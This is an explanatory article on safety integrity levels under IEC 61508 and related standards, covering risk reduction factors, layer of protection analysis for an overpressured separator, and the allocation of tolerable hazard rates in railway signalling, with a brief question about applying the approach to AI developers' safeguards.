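# Safety integrity levels and the allocation of required risk reduction across safeguards

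## Safety integrity levels and the division of risk reduction

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4, that specify how reliable an electronic safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers of chemical plants, railways and machines decide how often they can tolerate a given accident, estimate how often it would happen without protection, and divide the necessary reduction among several safeguards. They express an electronic safeguard's share as a SIL.

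### Hazards, demands and safeguards

In the university lecture notes *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a washing machine. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case the spinning drum and the water, which hurt no one while the door stays shut. The *hazardous event* is the event that leads to harm if nothing stops it, in this case the door opening while the machine runs. The consequences can range from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

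*Risk* combines the frequency of a hazardous event with the severity of its consequences, in the simplest version by multiplying them. Each consequence needs its own frequency. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, illustrates this with cycling. A regular cyclist is certain to get scratched eventually and has a small chance of being killed. Combining the certainty with the severity of a scratch makes cycling look about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death makes cycling look like jumping off a tall building.

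Ladkin also criticized the standard's first definition of a hazardous event, which required actual harm. An Airbus A340 overran the runway at Quito in November 2007 and was damaged beyond repair, but nobody was hurt, so under that definition no hazardous event had occurred. Most engineers Ladkin knew used the term more broadly, for an accident or its direct precursor. The broader definition is more useful because a safeguard has to act before anyone is hurt.

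A *safeguard*, or protection layer, is anything that engineers credit with preventing or limiting a hazardous event, whether equipment, software, a person or a procedure. Suppose the washing machine has a sensor that detects whether the drum is turning, a control board that reads the sensor, and an electric bolt that keeps the door locked until the drum stops. This chain of sensor, logic unit and actuator is a *safety instrumented function* (SIF), an electronic safeguard that brings a process to a safe state or keeps it there. A printed warning on the door is a weak safeguard, but not a SIF.

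A *demand* is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. In this case, a demand occurs when somebody pulls at the door in the middle of a cycle. If that happens once every two years, and the lock fails on average at one demand in 200, the door will open on a moving drum about once in 400 years. The lock then has an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.005. The reciprocal, 200, is its *risk reduction factor*. Designers do this calculation in reverse, starting from the frequency they can tolerate and working out the PFDavg that each safeguard must achieve.

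### Four levels, two modes

IEC 61508 grades safety functions on one of two scales, depending on how often they have to act. The risk reduction factors in the table are the reciprocals of the PFDavg values.

| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, PFH (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
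| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Lundteigen puts the boundary between the scales at one demand a year. A function that faces fewer demands than that, on average, works in *low-demand mode*, and one that faces more works in *high-demand mode*. In *continuous mode*, the function operates all the time as part of normal running, as many railway signalling and machinery functions do. The door lock of a home washing machine is probably a low-demand function, but in a launderette, where customers tug at doors every day, the same lock is a high-demand function.

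Two measures are needed because the time between a fault and the next pull on the door varies. At home, a broken lock can go unnoticed for a year or more, so the relevant measure is PFDavg, the average probability that the lock is already broken when somebody pulls the door. In the launderette, somebody pulls the door within hours of the fault, so almost every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event. The relevant measure there is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour.

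A PFH of 10⁻⁵ is nearly equivalent to a PFDavg of 0.1 for a function with one demand a year. The numbers look far apart because PFH is measured per hour and PFDavg per demand. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is about 0.09 per year, while a function that fails one time in ten, with one demand a year, fails about 0.1 times per year. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) reproduced a table from an early draft that made the match easier to see because it stated the failures of high-demand functions per year.

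A function with a PFDavg above 0.1 is too unreliable to earn any SIL. The standard treats a PFDavg below 0.00001 as unrealistic for a single function, and designers who need that much risk reduction have to change the design or add another safeguard. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they doubt that anyone can build and run such a function. Railway signalling uses SIL 4 widely, and Lundteigen attributes this to railways having few other systems that can provide some of the risk reduction.

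### What a SIL demands of a design

A SIL consists of a numerical failure target, a minimum of hardware redundancy, and a prescribed rigour of development. A function must satisfy all three, and a surplus on one does not make up for a shortfall on another.

The failure target is the range in the table, and it applies to the whole chain from sensor to actuator. Engineers calculate the expected PFDavg or PFH from the components' failure rates. This calculation mainly covers *random failures*, which come from wear or chance.

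The redundancy requirement exists because engineers do not fully trust that calculation. If the failure rates entered are optimistic, the result is too favorable and the design ends up too simple. The standard expresses the requirement as *hardware fault tolerance*, the number of dangerous faults that a group of components can have and still do its job. A single sensor has a tolerance of zero, while two sensors have a tolerance of one if either can trigger the function.

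The fault tolerance a SIL requires depends on how well engineers understand the device. In a SIL 2 function that measures pressure, a simple transmitter with well-known failure modes may be used alone if 75% of its failures are either safe or caught by diagnostics. A more complex transmitter, whose failure modes engineers cannot list with certainty, needs a duplicate even if that share is 85%. Devices with a long and well-documented service record can follow another route, which requires no spare at SIL 1 or at SIL 2 in low-demand mode, a fault tolerance of one at SIL 3, and a fault tolerance of two at SIL 4. This route requires a more cautious failure rate in the calculation, which may lead the designer to add redundancy anyway.

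Rigour of development addresses *systematic failures*, which result from mistakes in specification, design or operation. These failures are not random, because the system fails again whenever the triggering circumstances recur, and an identical spare fails with it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an article that dates from the drafting of the standard in the 1990s, states that it is difficult and often impossible to put a probability on the failure of complex systems that contain software. It also reports that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, analysed 34 control-system incidents and found that in 60% of them the cause was present before the system went into service. Brazendale, who worked at the HSE, cautioned that 34 incidents are too few for statistical significance, though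 studies of software had also traced most faults to errors in the specification.

Since nobody could measure this kind of reliability directly, the standard prescribes effort instead. Its tables list techniques and how strongly the standard recommends each one at each SIL. For example, developers must document every step at all four levels, but the required thoroughness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Formal methods, which express a specification in mathematics, have no recommendation at SIL 1 and a mild one from SIL 2 upwards. For software, it is contested whether the prescribed effort achieves the failure rate specified for the same SIL.

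### Functions have SILs, plants and components do not

Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which draws on the IEC's own explanations, defines a SIL as a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one. People in the trade speak of "a SIL 2 valve" or even "a SIL 3 plant", but both phrases are wrong if taken literally. A plant has many safety functions, each protecting against its own hazardous event and each with its own required level, so an engineer could learn nothing about any of them from a single grade for the whole site.

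The component version of the error is more tempting because certification companies issue documents called SIL certificates. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that a SIL n component is one that can support functions up to that level. A function containing the component may still fall short of it. Suppose a sensor, a logic unit and a valve each have a PFDavg of 0.004, which is within the SIL 2 range. The function fails if any one of them fails, so their probabilities roughly add to 0.012, which is only SIL 1. Chemical Engineering's *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions* lists the belief that a SIL 2-capable device is enough for compliance as one of the errors it corrects.

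Early texts may have contributed to the confusion. The ILO article refers throughout to the level of a safety-related *system*, and the draft that Brazendale described gave a programmable system the highest SIL of any function it carried. The underlying rule, that a logic unit serving several functions has to be good enough for the most demanding of them, is sound.

### From relays to the third edition

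Until the 1980s, the logic in safety systems consisted of electromechanical relays, wired together so that an engineer could trace what would happen. Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run plant and machinery, then came into use, but many specialists doubted that they belonged in a safety role. Lundteigen recalls their objections that software was harder to inspect than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden until some rare condition triggered them, and that it was so easy to change that a modification might introduce a new fault. Problems in early installations supported these doubts. The ILO Encyclopaedia mentions poorly planned projects, inadequate safety requirements and documentation that nobody had properly checked against the plant as built.

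Brazendale explained that a computer has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all, so the emphasis had to move from finding mistakes at the end to preventing them throughout development. According to the same paper, the process industries kept computers out of direct safety roles until shortly before 1995 and relied on relief valves and relay-based trips.

Britain's HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981. In December 1984 a minister told Parliament that fuller draft guidance had gone to industry for comment and would appear in 1985 (Hansard, 1984), but it was not published until 1987. Readers of those guidelines asked for a general standard, which the IEC began to develop, while American and German bodies produced their own documents. Easton (2024) writes in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* that the first edition of IEC 61508,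 published in 1998, took more than two decades of effort. Brazendale's account of the draft already contains a warning against "the numbers game", because shared causes and systematic faults limit what any protection system can achieve, regardless of the calculated figures.

IEC 61508 is a general standard used mainly by manufacturers of safety equipment. Other standards adapt it to particular industries. IEC 61511 covers process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, and plant owners and engineering companies use it when they assemble certified products into working safety functions. PERA's *What are Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS/SIL)?* dates the first edition of IEC 61511 to 2003 and the second to 2016. An amendment followed in 2017, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) combines it with the main part of the second edition. That text is still current. The package sold as "IEC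 61511:2026", IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), is a bundle of five existing documents, the newest from 2020, rather than a new edition.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is in force, and a third is close. Voting on the new edition's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, expects publication in early 2027. Its guide, *What is IEC 61508?*, lists ten parts, up from seven in the 2010 edition. The new text distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a developer has achieved, which should help reduce the misuse of SILs for components. It also clarifies how its scope applies to artificial intelligence, largely by referring to outside guidance. Other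 standards still deal with most aspects of deliberate attack, and IEC limits its binding requirements on malicious action to the analysis of hazards and risks.

Companies that develop AI models also rely on several safeguards, including training, monitoring and access controls. Anthropic, one of these companies, already grades its measures in AI Safety Levels. Can such a developer divide the reliability it needs among its safeguards by setting a target for each, as chemical plant engineers do?

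## An overpressured separator tank: from tolerable frequency to a target for each safeguard

On an oil and gas installation, a separator is a closed tank where a mixture of gas and liquid settles so that each can leave through its own pipe. The control system regulates the pressure by adjusting a valve on the outlet. If a fault closes that valve, the mixture keeps flowing in, the pressure rises, and the tank may burst, releasing contents that can explode in air. Lundteigen uses such a tank to show how engineers derive a target for each safeguard.

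### Finding the hazardous event

Engineers usually look for events like this in a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a workshop in which people who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance go through the drawings section by section. For each section, they combine a property of the process, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "reverse". They then ask what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For "more pressure" in the separator, they identify the closed outlet valve as a cause. In Lundteigen's worksheet, the event scores five out of five for both frequency and severity, meaning it happens at least about once a year and could kill several people.

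The team also records the safeguards already in the design. Apart from the control system, the separator has two. A shutdown function measures the pressure and closes the inlet valve when the reading is too high. A purely mechanical relief valve opens under excess pressure and releases gas to the flare, where it burns. The relief valve cannot have a SIL, because the functional safety standards do not cover mechanical equipment, but it can still provide part of the risk reduction.

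Overpressure does not always burst a tank. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), which reproduces IEC's 2003 guidance on applying IEC 61511, notes that many vessels have passed a test above their design pressure and might only leak. A team that relies on this assumption has to document it, because it holds only as long as someone controls corrosion.

### From a tolerable frequency to a risk reduction factor

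The calculation needs a *tolerable frequency*, the highest acceptable rate of the hazardous event. The company or its regulator sets this frequency, not the standard. IEC's (2016) guidance on determining SILs for process plants therefore offers a framework but does not specify the SIL for any particular application.

Choosing a tolerable frequency is uncomfortable because any figure above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable. According to Lundteigen, the offshore industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, once in 10,000 years. The limit is often ten times stricter for a single hazardous event that could cause such a loss. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) gives a sample scale on which an event that kills up to three people may happen once in 330,000 years. The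 Energy Institute's *Guidance on safety integrity level determination for safety instrumented systems* (2020) asks companies to justify the basis for such targets.

Suppose that without safeguards the separator would exceed its design pressure once in 5 years, and that the company tolerates this once in 10,000 years. The required *risk reduction factor* (RRF) is the initial frequency divided by the tolerable one:

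RRF = (1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

The safeguards together may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. A single electronic function could meet this target alone with a PFDavg of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 range. The company could also combine an electronic function that has a PFDavg of 0.01 with another safeguard, such as the relief valve, that fails on one demand in 20. The pressure becomes uncontrolled only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A PFDavg of exactly 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen uses the stricter level, SIL 2.

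Engineers generally prefer to share the required risk reduction among several safeguards. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues describe as reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a requirement for SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a reason to ask whether the design relies too heavily on electronics. Similarly, the Bureau of Indian Standards advises that a company that chooses instruments over a traditional device such as a relief valve should be able to defend that choice if a regulator challenges it.

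Neither version of the calculation includes a margin for uncertainty. In some countries, meeting the target is only part of a company's duty. Under the British principle that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a company whose risk falls in the wide range between unacceptable and negligible has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a cheap change would reduce the separator's event frequency below one in 10,000 years, the company should probably make it.

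### Layer of protection analysis

So far we have considered one cause of overpressure in the tank, but in practice there are several, and a safeguard that works against one may be useless against another. *Layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), developed by the Center for Chemical Process Safety in the United States, accounts for this with a table that has one row per cause.

For each cause, the team multiplies how often it occurs by each safeguard's probability of failure, using 1 for any safeguard that would not help. The result is the frequency with which that cause leads to the hazardous event. The team then adds the rows and compares the total with the tolerable frequency.

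In Lundteigen's analysis, the existing safeguards leave one hazardous event every 833 years, or 0.0012 per year. The target is one every 10,000 years. The rows below are illustrative and add up to the same total as the analysis. The shutdown function fails on one demand in 100 and the relief valve on one in ten, as in one of Lundteigen's simpler examples.

| Cause | Frequency per year | Control system | Shutdown function | Relief valve | Burst tanks per year |
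|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control fault closes the outlet valve | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Surge of gas from upstream | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Fire beneath the tank | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0012 |

The fire is a thousand times rarer than the surge but contributes as much to the total. Closing the inlet does not stop a fire from heating the tank, so only the relief valve helps.

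The total is 12 times too high. To reduce it, Lundteigen adds a new electronic function that opens a separate set of valves and releases the contents of the tank to the flare. The function has a PFDavg of 0.05 and works against every cause, so the total is multiplied by 0.05, which gives 0.00006 per year, or one burst tank in about 16,700 years. A PFDavg of 0.05 is in the SIL 1 range, and the company develops the function to SIL 1 requirements. The company could instead have improved the shutdown function or the relief valve, which would have avoided the complexity of another system.

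Specifying only "SIL 1" would be inadequate here. With a function at the weak end of that range, with a PFDavg just under 0.1, the tank would burst about once in 8,300 years, which misses the target. The designers also need the required PFDavg, which is 0.083 or lower. This value depends heavily on the tolerable frequency. If the target were one burst in 100,000 years, the same function would need a PFDavg of 0.0083, which is SIL 2.

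### What makes a layer independent

Multiplying along a row is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An *independent protection layer* is a safeguard that works whatever caused the event and whether or not the other credited safeguards have failed.

If the new function used the same pressure transmitter as the shutdown function, neither would act when the transmitter stuck at a normal reading. The probability that both fail would be at least the probability that the transmitter has failed, which could be far higher than 0.01 × 0.05. Separate transmitters of the same model can also fail together, for example because the same deposits plug both connections. Engineers allow for this with a *beta factor*, the fraction of one component's dangerous failures that also affect the other.

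The new function and the relief valve use different technologies, which protects against many shared faults. But both send gas to the flare system, so a blocked flare line could defeat both. A team that credits both in full is assuming that such a blockage is too rare to matter, and should check that assumption.

A layer must also be able to stop the event on its own. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a company needs an RRF of 1,000 against overpressure and combines a SIL 2 function that measures pressure with a SIL 1 function that measures liquid level. Their RRFs multiply to 1,000, but the pressure may already have passed the vessel's limit by the time the level sensor reacts.

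The same test applies to people. Foord and colleagues analysed a pipeline site where an operator could start a *blowdown*, a deliberate release that lowers the pressure in the plant, if the automatic function failed. They estimated that the operator would miss the alarm or fail to respond one time in ten, but they gave no credit for the operator's action because it still depended on part of the automatic function working.

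### Limits on control systems and alarms

Analysts can claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for the ordinary control system. A lower figure would be in the SIL 1 range, and companies do not normally develop control systems to the standard SIL 1 requires. Even a tenfold risk reduction needs some justification from reliability analysis or operating records, and controls on who can change the system's settings.

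If the control system caused the event, it usually gets no credit, which is why the first row of the table has a 1 in that column. A controller that has just closed the outlet valve by mistake is unlikely to open it again. The control system may still get credit if the part that failed is separate from the part that would respond. For example, if a flow control loop fails, a pressure control loop may get credit, provided it has its own transmitter, controller and valve.

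When a team counts control system failure as a cause, the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance also does not let it claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, unless the company has built the system to IEC 61511. Without this limit, a team could avoid the cap on credit by assuming that the control system hardly ever fails.

The company can also claim a factor of up to ten for an alarm that prompts an operator to act. The operator needs training, a documented response and enough time to carry it out. The alarm's sensor must not belong to the shutdown function, or to a control loop whose failure would create the demand. If the company wants to claim more than ten, the whole chain has to comply with IEC 61511, including the sensor, the alarm display, the operator and the equipment the operator uses.

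### Conditional modifiers

Besides safeguards, a LOPA can include *conditional modifiers*, which are the probabilities of circumstances that the harm depends on, such as a spark igniting the gas or a person standing nearby. They are legitimate in principle but easy to abuse, because they lower the calculated risk without anyone having to build or test anything.

Foord and colleagues give the example of a gas compressor whose control system is assumed to fail once in ten years. When it fails, gas may escape into the compressor building and explode, killing two people. They put the probability of ignition at 0.1 because the building contains explosion-proof equipment, and the probability that someone is inside at 1/72 because staff spend at most 20 minutes a day there while the compressor runs. They give no credit for the control system, since its failure caused the event, or for operators,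 who have no time to respond. This leaves 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/72, or about 0.00014 fatal explosions per year. To meet a target of one in ten million years, the electronic function needs a PFDavg of 0.0007, which is SIL 3. A valve closing downstream could add the same frequency again, and covering both causes would require a PFDavg of about 0.00036.

Without the factor for staff presence, the control-system row comes to 0.01 explosions per year and requires a PFDavg of 0.00001, the lowest the standard accepts for any single function. The assumption about how long people stay in the building therefore lowers the calculated risk as much as a good SIL 1 function would.

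The factor of 1/72 would be right if people entered the building at times unrelated to the failure, but the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance warns that this is often untrue. Some hazards arise only during start-up, when staff are always present, and a developing fault can draw people in to investigate. If somebody were in the building during half of the failures, fatal explosions would be 36 times as frequent as calculated.

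A modifier can also be wrong because it does not match the target. It makes sense to include the probability of ignition if the company has set a tolerable frequency for explosions, but not if the target is for burst tanks, as in the separator example, because the tank bursts whether or not the gas ignites. The Energy Institute wants companies to have robust evidence for these assumptions and to manage them for as long as the plant operates. For example, a rule that staff may spend only 20 minutes a day in a building can easily lapse when the maintenance schedule changes, and nobody may remember that a safety calculation depended on it.

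### The electronic function gets the remainder

The team normally fills in every other column before it sets a target for the new electronic function. According to Foord and colleagues, the required PFDavg is the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency that remains after the other layers are counted. The electronic function must provide the remaining risk reduction, so overestimating what any other layer provides lowers the SIL set for the electronic function.

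The relief valve on the separator shows how large the effect can be. Lundteigen's example credits it with a factor of 10, while Foord and colleagues write that relief valves usually qualify for 100 or more. Either figure could pass in a workshop. With the illustrative rows above, they lead to different designs:

| Failure probability of the relief valve | Frequency without the new function | PFDavg the new function needs | Required SIL |
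|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Once in 8,300 years | 0.83 | None |
| 0.1 | Once in 833 years | 0.083 | SIL 1 |
| 1 (no credit) | Once in 83 years | 0.0083 | SIL 2 |

A team that enters 0.01 will conclude that the tank almost meets its target and that a minor improvement is enough. If the valve actually fails one time in ten, the tank will burst ten times as often as the team calculated. The team could not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic, because the table is consistent with either number. After the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, examined how real studies had handled such judgments.

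Companies have a financial incentive to make optimistic assumptions. Foord and colleagues note that functions at SIL 2 and above bring significant costs for redundancy, engineering, maintenance and testing, which a company avoids if the other columns make a high SIL unnecessary. A deliberately pessimistic analysis would be safer but could lead the company to spend that money on a function the plant does not need. The best defence of LOPA is probably that it puts each assumption in its own cell, where a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it.

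### Risk graphs and event trees

LOPA is one of several methods illustrated in IEC 61508-5 and IEC 61511-3. Another, the *risk graph*, is quicker. The team picks a category for the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed, whether they could escape, and how often the function has to act, and a branching chart leads from these choices to a SIL. Foord and colleagues report that a team can assess about 25 functions a day this way, compared with about five using LOPA. The risk graph is less precise, because each category can span a factor of ten and the errors compound. For a new plant with many functions, they recommend starting with a risk graph and repeating the assessment with LOPA for every function that comes out at SIL 2 or higher.

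An *event tree* is better suited to safeguards that limit the harm after the hazardous event, such as gas detectors and sprinklers. It starts from the event and splits into two branches at each safeguard, one for success and one for failure, so each path ends in an outcome with its own frequency. The probability at each branch can depend on what happened earlier. In Lundteigen's example, firefighters have a 90% chance of putting out a fire if the detection system works and a 50% chance if it fails. A LOPA row cannot easily represent this dependence because it uses a single fixed number for each safeguard.

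IEC warns in its guidance that all of these methods can understate the risk if the team neglects common causes or assumes the layers are independent when they are not. It adds that functions in high-demand or continuous mode may need other techniques.

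## Railway signalling: dividing a tolerable hazard rate among functions that work continuously

A railway signal works continuously, unlike the shutdown function on the separator tank, which acts only when the pressure rises. The signal shows every approaching driver whether the track ahead is free, and if it wrongly shows green, the next train may run into the one in front. No other fault has to occur first, so there is no separate demand frequency to multiply by a probability of failure. Engineers instead limit the signal's rate of dangerous failures per hour.

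Railway engineers call a condition such as a wrongly green signal a *hazard*, and the highest rate they accept for it the *tolerable hazard rate* (THR). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), for example, concerns a module that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. The hazard is that the module reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, and the THR for this hazard is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in about 1,140 years of operation.

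### The railway sets the rate and the supplier divides it

Two European standards govern this work. EN 50126 covers the safety process for railway systems in general, and its second part, *EN 50126-2* (EVS, 2017), gives methods for deriving safety requirements and dividing them among subsystems. EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) applies to electronic signalling.

The method comes from *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* (2001), a report by CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. The railway standards of the time explained how to meet a SIL but gave little guidance on how to derive one from the risk. A working group began to address this in March 1998, and it divided the work between the railway and the supplier. The railway identifies the hazards, decides what risk is tolerable and derives a THR for each hazard. The supplier designs the system, analyses what could cause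 each hazard and divides the THR among the functions involved. The list of hazards and THRs separates the two tasks, so the railway can keep its risk analysis when a supplier proposes a different design.

Each function's share is its *tolerable functional failure rate*, which determines its SIL. The bands match those of IEC 61508 for continuous operation:

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | One failure per function in |
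|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

EN 50129 has no separate scale for failures per demand, because most modern signalling works continuously and engineers can model the rest as continuous. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), door management on the Copenhagen Metro is SIL 3, and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4. If a function needs a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the supplier has to divide it into independent sub-functions or combine a SIL 4 function with other technical or operational measures.

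A new edition of EN 50129 appeared in May 2026 (in Britain, BSI's *BS EN 50129*, 2026), and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by 31 May 2029. Its foreword lists changes to testing, tools, cybersecurity and other areas, but none to the allocation of SILs. The contents list of the Slovak version, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), still includes the SIL table and the method for combining two channels.

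### The EU's design targets

A railway that derived very strict THRs could keep out equipment that its neighbours accept. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) limits such exclusions with two design targets for electronic functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the supplier need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷.

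"Directly" means that no additional failure has to occur. If something outside the system, such as an operating rule, would also have to fail, the supplier may use a less demanding target after showing that the overall level of safety is the same. A country can demand more than the EU targets only through a formally notified national rule intended to preserve its existing level of safety.

The targets apply to a function, and the regulation rules out using them for a country's whole railway. If 10,000 trains each had one function that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and all ran around the clock, such a failure would occur across the fleet about every 11 years.

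### A level crossing as a fault tree

A level crossing that stays open to road traffic while a train approaches is a hazard. Suppose the railway sets the THR for it at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 285 years at any one crossing. The supplier draws a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its causes. The tree below simplifies an example in the CENELEC report and uses its failure rates.

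| Cause | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| The crossing does not detect the train | 10⁻⁷ |
| The controller fails | 10⁻⁷ |
| The power supply fails without anyone noticing | 10⁻⁷ |
| The warning lights and the barriers both fail | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Any one of these causes is enough to leave the crossing open, so an *OR gate* connects them to the hazard, and their rates add. Each function therefore needs a stricter target than the crossing as a whole, and every further cause the supplier identifies leaves less of the tolerable rate for the others. A rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and EN 50129 assigns it to SIL 2.

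The last row is different because either the lights or the barriers can keep road users off the track if the other fails, so an *AND gate* connects the two failures. In the CENELEC example, the lights and the barriers may each fail at 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1, although together they must achieve 10⁻⁷.

### Two channels and the time to find a fault

Two rates per hour cannot simply be multiplied, since the result would be a rate per hour squared. The missing factor is the time for which the first fault stays in place. Suppose channel A fails. If the system needs a time T_A to detect the fault and enforce a safe state, the probability that channel B fails in the meantime is about B's failure rate times T_A. The failures can also occur in the opposite order, with B's fault lasting T_B. Adding the two cases gives

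combined rate ≈ rate A × rate B × (T_A + T_B)

For two channels that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, with every fault found and made safe within an hour, the result is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 2, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The same two channels do far worse if faults stay hidden for longer:

| Time to find a fault and make it safe | Combined rate per hour | Once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 570,000 years |
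| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 24,000 years |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 780 years |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 65 years |

One channel alone would fail about once in 11 years, and adding a second channel that staff check once a year reduces the failure rate only by a factor of six. Shortening the detection time from a month to an hour reduces the combined failure rate by a factor of 730. To get the same improvement from better parts, the supplier would have to make each channel 27 times as reliable, which is probably much harder than comparing their outputs more often.

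Faults in the lights and barriers at the crossing are less urgent. At a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour each, the two meet their joint target of 10⁻⁷ per hour if the railway finds and deals with faults within about six weeks. If it found them only at a yearly inspection, this branch alone would exceed the THR for the entire crossing.

The formula is an approximation for constant failure rates and short detection times. NEN's text of the standard gives the example of two channels that each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour. With a detection time of 1,000 hours, the pair is only about ten times better than one channel. The formula is also inaccurate at that detection time, because each channel has roughly a 10% chance of failing within a single detection period. If nobody has planned a means of detection, the standard sets the detection time equal to the lifetime of the system.

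Signalling can use very short detection times because it usually has a safe state, which is to stop the trains. In a common design, two computers work out separately whether a signal may show green, and a comparator keeps it red unless they agree. The railway loses time while staff repair the fault, but the repair time does not enter the hazard rate calculation because the faulty system can no longer give a dangerous output. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard requires that no single random hardware fault can create a hazard, whatever the calculated rate.

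### Proving independence before using an AND gate

The two-channel formula leaves out any cause that disables both channels at once. If 1% of the failures in the 10⁻⁵ example affected both, these shared failures would occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the calculated rate. EN 50129 therefore requires the supplier to analyse common causes before combining the failures of two separate units with an AND gate.

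How much independence the supplier must prove depends on what the AND gate is used for. Two identical computers with separate power supplies and good insulation may be independent with respect to random hardware faults, in which case the supplier can use the formula to calculate their combined failure rate. But both computers run the same software, so a software fault would produce the same error in both. Each must therefore meet the full SIL of the function they perform together.

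To give each function a lower SIL, the supplier must also rule out shared systematic faults. The two functions must use different approaches or technology, each must be able to prevent the hazard alone, and neither may rely on the other's output. Lights and barriers can meet these conditions if the supplier analyses their common controller and power supply separately, as in the fault tree above.

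The last condition is easy to overlook. An interlocking may send information about which sections of track are occupied to a radio block centre, the computer that sends trains permission to move. If the interlocking reports an occupied section as free, the radio block centre will send a train into it. The functions therefore form a chain and their failure rates add, even though they look like two layers of protection.

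Even after a successful proof, the standard requires some work to follow the higher SIL. This includes writing the original requirements, before the two functions exist, and testing the complete system, after they are joined, because a mistake at either stage can affect both functions. A comparator that both functions depend on must also follow the higher SIL.

### Can two lower SILs make a higher one?

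Jansen and Schäbe (2004), in *Computer Architectures And Safety Integrity Level Apportionment*, examined SIL apportionment across industrial, railway and defence standards, some of which give rules for reaching a higher SIL by combining components in a system's architecture. Menon, Iacovelli and Kirner (2020), in *Using SIL Arithmetic to Design Safe and Secure Systems*, call this "SIL arithmetic".

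IEC 61508 allows a gain of one level when independent elements are combined. Microchip, a chip manufacturer, summarises the rule in its *Rationale*: two sufficiently independent elements, each capable of SIL 2, can together support SIL 3 at most. *A Safety Allocation Methodology for a New Train Development* (Cozzarin, 2017) goes further. Its example hazard is a train travelling too fast, with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Two SIL 2 functions together meet this target: a speed display that reads too low at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and an overspeed protection that fails one time in 500. A SIL 1 display with a SIL 3 protection would also meet it.

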